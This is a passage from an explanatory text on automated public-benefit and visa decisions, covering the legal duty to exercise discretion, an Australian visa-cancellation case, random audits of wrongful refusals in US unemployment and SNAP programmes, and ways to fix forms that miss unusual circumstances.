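Australian law already allowed computers to make social security decisions and treated those decisions as the department head's own. The cancellations were still unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion Parliament had created.

Courts in Britain, Australia and other common law countries have long required officials who have discretion to use it. An agency may adopt a policy so that similar cases get similar answers, but it must not follow the policy so rigidly that an unusual case cannot succeed. Lawyers call this rigidity "fettering discretion".

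The leading British case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, reached the House of Lords in 1970. The government could give grants for new industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The judges accepted the policy, but Lord Reid held that an official with discretion must not "shut his ears to an application". The company was entitled to have somebody consider its argument, but not to receive a grant.

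The doctrine therefore protects a fair hearing but does not guarantee a better result. It is unclear how many of the 964 job seekers would have kept their payments if officials had considered their circumstances.

To comply, officials would need to know what to consider before cancelling a payment, have time to consider it and be free to decide against cancelling. Adding a box marked "Cancel payment?" to the software would not be enough, because officials who ticked it every time would be following a rigid rule, and their decisions could still be unlawful. The Ombudsman's guide for agencies recommends that systems not restrict the discretion that the law gives to officials. It notes that Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises agencies to get outside legal advice before automating a discretion.

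The doctrine has no effect where the law leaves no discretion, as under Australia's aged care rules. It also would not have helped the next man the Ombudsman wrote about, because his record triggered a mandatory rule.

### When officials will not check the result

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a man it calls Mr D, who lived in Australia with his wife and two children. He had applied for a protection visa and held a bridging visa that let him stay and work in the meantime. When the Department of Home Affairs refused the protection visa, he appealed to a tribunal, which dealt with his case and his wife's in different divisions.

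He won, and one division of the tribunal sent his application back to the department to reconsider. Three months later, the other division sent back his wife's application and noted that it had no jurisdiction over his, because the tribunal had already decided it.

The department recorded both results, but for the later one it recorded only that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, not why. Software treated this as meaning that Mr D had not made a proper appeal, and in October 2023 it automatically cancelled his bridging visa. The entry was accurate and the software applied a real rule, but only the omitted reason would have shown that the rule did not apply to him.

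His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, which contained that reason. The department told him to apply for a new bridging visa. It rejected his first application because it wrongly believed he had no valid visa application pending. It rejected his second because nobody had revoked the cancellation. That was true, but the department had everything it needed to see that the cancellation was unlawful.

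Mr D's employer had suspended him because he no longer had a visa, and the family had no income for more than two months. When he complained, the department replied that it could not review a decision it had already made, and told him not to keep complaining about it. It granted his third application without explaining what had gone wrong.

An official could have resolved this by reading one document. Staff instead treated the software's result as a fact about Mr D and refused him again because of it. Finnish law gives officials a clearer remedy, because an authority may withdraw its own decision and decide again if the decision clearly rested on an incomplete investigation. New Zealand's standard would have required a reviewer with the power to look beyond the entry that triggered the cancellation.

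The Ombudsman recommended that the department apologise, tell Mr D how to claim compensation, and change how it records tribunal decisions. It also recommended a review of why the correction took over two months and whether the automation had enough safeguards. The department accepted all the recommendations.

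## Counting the missed cases and correcting the form

The department agreed to change its records only after Mr D complained. An agency that relies on complaints to find its mistakes will learn of few of them.

### Why appeals and complaints undercount

People appeal only if they suspect a decision is wrong, know they can challenge it and think it is worth the trouble. An applicant whose situation does not fit the form may never suspect an error, because the reason in the notice matches the record. If the applicant does appeal, an official may check the same record and confirm the refusal.

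Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 400 of them realise it, a quarter of those appeal and half of the appeals succeed, the agency's statistics will show 100 appeals and 50 mistakes. People also give up partway through the appeals process. In American health insurance, KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that the number of external appeals was only 4% of the number of internal appeals that insurers rejected.

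The number of cases escalated to staff has the same weakness. It measures their workload but not how many cases never reached them, and agencies can't work that out from their other records because they rarely learn what happened to the people they refused.

### Interviewing a random sample

The agency can estimate how many misfit cases it missed by interviewing a random sample of the applicants it refused. Suppose it refused 50,000 people in a year, and over the same period reviewers corrected another 600 misfit cases that had been escalated to them. Reviewers now interview 400 of the 50,000, chosen at random, and ask open questions, such as whether anything about their situation had no place on the form. They find that the agency wrongly refused 8 of the 400 because their situation did not fit the form.

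That is 2% of the sample, which suggests about 1,000 of the 50,000 people. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 3.9%, the limits of a 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were below 0.9%, a sample of 400 would contain 8 or more misfits less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above 3.9%, the sample would contain 8 or fewer less than 2.5% of the time.

If escalation caught *E* misfits and *M* remain among the refusals, it caught *E* / (*E* + *M*) of them all.

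| | Misfits among the refusals | Share that escalation caught |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 435 | 58% |
| Best estimate | 1,000 | 38% |
| Upper limit | 1,950 | 24% |

Before the audit, the agency knew only that it had helped 600 people. It now knows that it probably missed more misfits than it caught, though it can't rule out having caught a little over half. With 1,600 interviews and 32 misfits, the estimated range for the share caught would narrow to between about 30% and 47%. Even if a sample of 400 contained no misfits, there could still be as many as about 460 among the 50,000.

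The interviews are essential, because reviewers who only reread the files would have only the records the software used. Even with interviews, the audit leaves out people who abandoned the form and people who received too little. To find them, the agency would need separate samples of unfinished applications and of awards.

### America's audit of unemployment refusals

Since 2001, American states have audited random samples of refused unemployment claims, at least 150 a year for each of three types of refusal. According to the Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement B*, investigators review the agency's records and contact claimants, employers and others who may have relevant information, such as a doctor or a school. The table shows the national results for July 2022 to June 2023.

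| Reason for refusal | Refusals | Wrongly refused | Wrongly refused and not yet corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little past work or pay | 1,430,307 | 11.26% | 9.58% |
| How the last job ended | 1,406,929 | 11.05% | 9.36% |
| Other conditions, such as being available for work | 3,296,361 | 12.94% | 10.79% |

Together these rates imply about 743,000 wrongful refusals. The agencies or an appeal had already corrected about 119,000 of them, or 16%. Appeals decided after the investigations ended may have corrected more, because investigators are supposed to finish most cases within 60 days. Some of these claimants would have received nothing anyway because they failed another condition. *Workers Denied* (2025), by NELP, a workers' rights campaign group, puts the share of improper refusals at between 9% and 19% over ten years, which suggests a lasting problem.

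These figures cover every kind of wrongful refusal, including those in which an agency misapplied the law, so they do not show how many claimants had a situation that did not fit the form. The method would also miss some of these claimants, because investigators look only at the issue behind the refusal and judge it by the state's written law and policy. If the policy overlooks a claimant's circumstances, they will record the refusal as correct.

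Investigators who audit refused claims often do not speak to the claimant. The Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* shows that they did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of the audited refusals in the 2024 results, depending on the type of refusal. The department says that missing responses do not bias its results significantly, because investigators have other sources. That is reasonable for a wage, which an employer can confirm, but the claimant may be the only person who knows about an unusual circumstance.

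### What an audit costs and why few agencies run one

The Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement A* (2024) estimates that auditing a refused claim takes state staff between 6.47 and 6.85 hours, at $58.13 an hour. Auditing 400 cases would therefore cost between $150,000 and $159,000, or about $3 for each of the 50,000 refusals. Interviewing every applicant in the audit would probably cost more, but the audit would still be cheap for an agency that handles tens of thousands of claims.

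Detecting a serious failure takes far fewer cases. According to the legal scholar Gilman, Michigan used its MiDAS software to accuse more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud over two years from 2013, with no human involvement, and an audit later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. At that rate, a random sample of 20 accusations from the first month would almost certainly have included at least 15 wrong ones.

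Cost is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of audits. Audits also produce bad news, and every wrongful refusal they find means another person the agency should now pay. Funding rules can add to the reluctance, as in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps). States run SNAP, and until now the federal government has paid for all the benefits. From October 2027, a state will pay up to 15% of them, depending on its payment error rate, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Quality Control* (2026). This rate covers payments that were too high or too low. It does not measure application denials, according to *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026) from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies.

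The national payment error rate for SNAP was 10.62% in 2025, according to USDA (2026), which oversees the program. A state that pays out $1 billion in benefits a year will owe $150 million if its error rate is 10%, but $100 million if it is 9.9%. Paying a household with complicated circumstances risks an error that counts against the state, whereas a wrongful refusal does not affect the rate. CBPP (2026), a think tank, reports that some states have responded partly by making it harder for eligible families to get SNAP.

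States audit SNAP refusals mainly by reviewing the household's file. Under eCFR's *Review of negative cases*, the current text of the federal regulation, a refusal is valid if documents in the file support the reason for it. The reviewer may contact the household only if the file does not settle the matter. The government checks more thoroughly for improper payments than for wrongful refusals. For households that receive SNAP, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) generally required a full field investigation.

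The results of the paper audit are also easy to misread. USDA's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) gives a national error rate of 43.81% for refusals and terminations, ranging from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. These rates include procedural faults in refusals that were otherwise correct, so they overstate wrongful refusals, though FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, treats them as the shares of eligible people whom states wrongly refused or cut off. FRAC also points out that the rates leave out some wrongful refusals, because when an applicant can't get through to a caseworker for the required interview, the state records a proper refusal for failing to complete it.

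### Testing the software with invented households

Researchers can find some gaps in a form without interviewing anyone. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, tested Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" website, which tells people whether they are likely to get five kinds of benefit before they apply. Because the state would not release the code, they built 68,983 realistic households, mostly from census data, and wrote a program to enter them into the site. A researcher trained in both law and computer science turned the eligibility rules into a second program, and they compared its answers with the site's.

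The website told every household that it did not qualify for subsidised child care, although at least 3,198 did. SNAP rules excluded the wages of a 16-year-old schoolboy who lived with his parents, but the website counted them and so turned his family away. It also told a family with an income of $828,500 that their children qualified for free or cheaper school meals, although the income limit was $55,815.

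In those cases the site had the facts it needed and used them wrongly. Sixteen other households had incomes too high for school meals but included a foster child, who qualifies whatever the family earns. The site had no question about foster children and turned all sixteen away. The researchers could notice the missing question because the census data recorded who was a foster child.

The site also required anyone interested in cash assistance to state whether each female household member between the ages of 10 and 60 had had an operation that prevents pregnancy. Escher and Banovic found no such condition in the cash assistance rules. They changed the answer to no for the 9,074 households where they had answered yes, and got the same results.

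An agency could run such a test before launching a form and again whenever the rules change. Outsiders can run it too, though it would be easier if governments published their code, as CPAG has asked the Department for Work and Pensions to do for Universal Credit. But the method covers only exceptions already in the law and facts already in the data. It would have caught the missing question about foster children, but not the Wisconsin child whose illness returned every holiday season.

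### From a reviewer's note to a new question

When an interview or an escalated case reveals a missing fact, the reviewer should write it down in plain words, along with the form question it belonged under, the evidence for it and the decision it would have led to. Other staff, or a language model, can then group similar notes. The groups have to come from the notes themselves, because sorting them into the form's existing categories would hide the gaps again.

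A named person with the authority to act then has to decide what to do about each group. The agency can add a question, ask for a change in the rule or leave such cases to officials' judgement. Sometimes rewording a question is enough. The Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025) links unclear application questions to wrongful refusals and to overpayments when people misreport part-time earnings.

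The choice depends on how many people share the circumstance, how much they lose, whether staff can check the fact and how much trouble another question would cause everyone else. Suppose that four of the eight misfits in the audit had borrowed money because they were short of it, and the software counted the loan as income. That suggests about 500 such people among the 50,000, although with only four cases the number could be anywhere from 140 to 1,270. If each lost £1,000, they lost about £500,000 in total. A 20-second question about loans would take 150,000 applicants about 830 hours, worth £10,000 at £12 an hour, so it is clearly worth asking. If only five people a year were affected, the applicants' time would be worth more than the £5,000 those people lost, unless the software asked the question only when a deposit took someone over the income limit.

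Staff would also struggle to check the answers to a question about loans. If they demanded a letter from the lender, people who had borrowed from a cousin might not be able to get one. A rule that ignored occasional deposits would avoid this problem, but it would mean paying some people who did have extra income.

The table applies the same reasoning to four people or groups whose circumstances the software did not take into account.

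| Circumstance | How common and how harmful | Can staff check it? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant under 35 once lived in supported homeless accommodation | Uncommon, but one woman built up over £2,000 of arrears | Yes, with the hostel | Ask private tenants under 35 |
| Two monthly salaries arrive in one assessment period | Perhaps 85,000 people, several times a year | Yes, from employers' reports | Change the rule |
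| A deposit in a South African grant applicant's account was a loan | Probably common, and it can cost the whole grant | Only sometimes | Change the rule on deposits |
| A child's severe illness returns every holiday season | Rare but serious | Yes, from medical records | Let an official decide and give written reasons |

Adding an option to an existing question is easier than adding a new question. Pennsylvania's website already listed family relationships, so its designers could have added "foster child" to the list. Escher and Banovic also suggest handling facts that a short form leaves out by telling everyone who might qualify that they might. More people would then apply unsuccessfully, but an unsuccessful application does less harm than a missed benefit.

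Even after a change is agreed, making it can take a long time. Before the US unemployment audit can adopt new federal standards for demographic data, the Department of Labor has to update its handbook and get it cleared, which takes about 18 months. It also has to update its software and train the states, which then have to change their own systems. Until a new field works, staff need a way to apply the exception by hand.

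Some known gaps stay open because nobody gives them priority. British law lets certain people, including prisoners and young people leaving local authority care, claim Universal Credit up to a month early, so that they have money when their other support ends. According to CPAG, the online system could not accept early claims, so some care leavers missed out. The department could have found this gap without an audit, because its own guidance named both groups.

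Caseworkers may also stop reporting problems. Saxena and Guha cite other researchers' prediction of "digital sclerosis", in which an agency's processes become rigid and its workers suggest fewer improvements. An agency can counter this by telling the person who wrote a note what it decided and why.

### Retraining on overrides

If the system uses a trained model, retraining the model on cases where officials overrode it is a poor substitute for these decisions. Officials override only the cases they see, which come mostly from people who spoke up. A model that treats their overrides as the right answers will also learn their prejudices.

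It can even make them worse. Suppose 100 people in each of two districts have the same unusual circumstance, which the form now records, and all are entitled to the benefit. Officials approve 60 people in one district and 30 in the other. A model that uses the applicant's district will learn to estimate a 60% chance of approval in the first and 30% in the second. If it approves everyone above 50%, it will approve all 100 people in the first district and none in the second. Leaving out the district may not help, because other fields, such as rent, can reveal it.

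The random audit gives better training data because applicants did not have to come forward and reviewers looked for the truth in every case. Reviewers can be biased too, so two should decide some cases independently. But an audit that finds 8 misfits in 400 refusals is far too small to train a model on a rare circumstance. It is safer for a person to write the exception as an explicit rule that everyone can read and that applies equally in both districts.

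### Every new category has an edge

An explicit exception can also leave out people with much the same problem. The British rule on double paydays leaves out people paid every four weeks, and Australia's priority route for motor neurone disease leaves out people with other diseases that progress as fast. Those left out have a new reason to complain once others get help, and the agency may believe it has solved the problem.

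Exceptions also interact. Each new yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible combinations of answers, from 1,024 with ten questions to 2,048 with eleven. Designers may test the new answer alone and miss a combination that the system handles wrongly.

When Escher and Banovic tested Pennsylvania's benefits website, the state had accumulated 22 categories of people who could get medical assistance and five tests for SNAP. Several of the website's mistakes involved exceptions, such as those for foster children, teenagers' wages and grandparents raising grandchildren. The state's manual still described a cash programme that had ended the month before. An agency that adds a category therefore has to test it together with the others, set a date for reviewing it and repeat the audit to see who is still missing.

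### Denmark's digital-ready laws

Denmark tries to prevent such complications by simplifying the law. In 2018 its political parties agreed that new legislation should be "digital-ready", and since July of that year ministries drafting a bill have had to consider how officials could administer it digitally. The policy allows discretion, but its principles call for simple and clear rules, objective criteria where possible, and shared definitions that let agencies reuse each other's data.

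One argument for this is that vague rules burden the people they are meant to help. Danish officials asked pensioners how often they ate with a friend because single pensioners get extra money and the law does not clearly define "single". Suppose the law counted any unmarried person as single if no other adult was registered at their address. Applicants would know whether they qualified, and software could pay them without asking anything. But two friends who shared a flat to save rent would lose the extra money, and an unmarried couple who kept separate addresses would get it.

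A simpler law can also reach people who would never have applied. Most Dutch parents need to do little to get child benefit because the rules depend on facts the government already holds. Relying less on an official's opinion also leaves less room for favouritism.

The main objection is that a simple rule removes misfit cases by making their circumstances irrelevant. If lawmakers abolished the exemption for former hostel residents, the British form would fit every tenant under 35, but the 29-year-old woman would still be behind on her rent.

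The effect of simplifying a rule depends on who pays for it. Suppose 1,000 young tenants get the lower rate of help with rent, except for 50 who are exempt and get £200 a month more. The government could abolish the exemption, which would take £10,000 a month from those 50 people, or give everyone the higher rate, which would cost it another £190,000 a month. Both rules are equally easy to automate, but a government that simplifies the law to save money is likely to abolish the exemption.

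An ordinary audit would miss the harm because reviewers compare each decision with the law, and the lower rate is correct under the new law. Reviewers would also have to record lawful decisions that were harsh because of the applicant's circumstances, and send those records to the ministry that wrote the law.
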